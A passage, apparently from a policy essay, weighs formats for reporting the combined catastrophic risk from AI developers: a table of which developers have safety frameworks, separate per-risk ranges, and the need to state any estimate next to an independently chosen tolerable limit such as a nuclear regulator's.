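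Finally, a report could leave out probabilities and publish a table of which developers have frameworks, which risks they cover and which safeguards are missing. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks is close to this. Anyone can check the entries against the published documents, and the table would show at a glance that Developer D has promised nothing. But a reader who saw that three of four developers had frameworks might think most of the risk was covered, when more than two-thirds of it comes from the fourth. Developers could also fill the gaps with vague promises. And the table couldn't show whether the risk was acceptable.

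For now, the most defensible report would combine a coverage table with a separate range for each risk type, omitting any range the evidence doesn't support. This format would be harder to misquote than a single figure such as a temperature, though less memorable.

Any published figure could make weak pledges look adequate. Suppose the four developers would create a 14% annual risk without safeguards and a 1.4% risk with everything they have promised. A company could truthfully announce that the industry's pledges, if fully honored, cut the risk by 90%, and a newspaper might leave out the condition. The remaining risk would still be 1,400 times what ONR would tolerate from a nuclear site. The report should give the estimate and its comparison with the tolerable limit in the same sentence. Someone other than the developers should choose that limit before the estimate is known, so that nobody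 can pick a limit that makes the result look acceptable.
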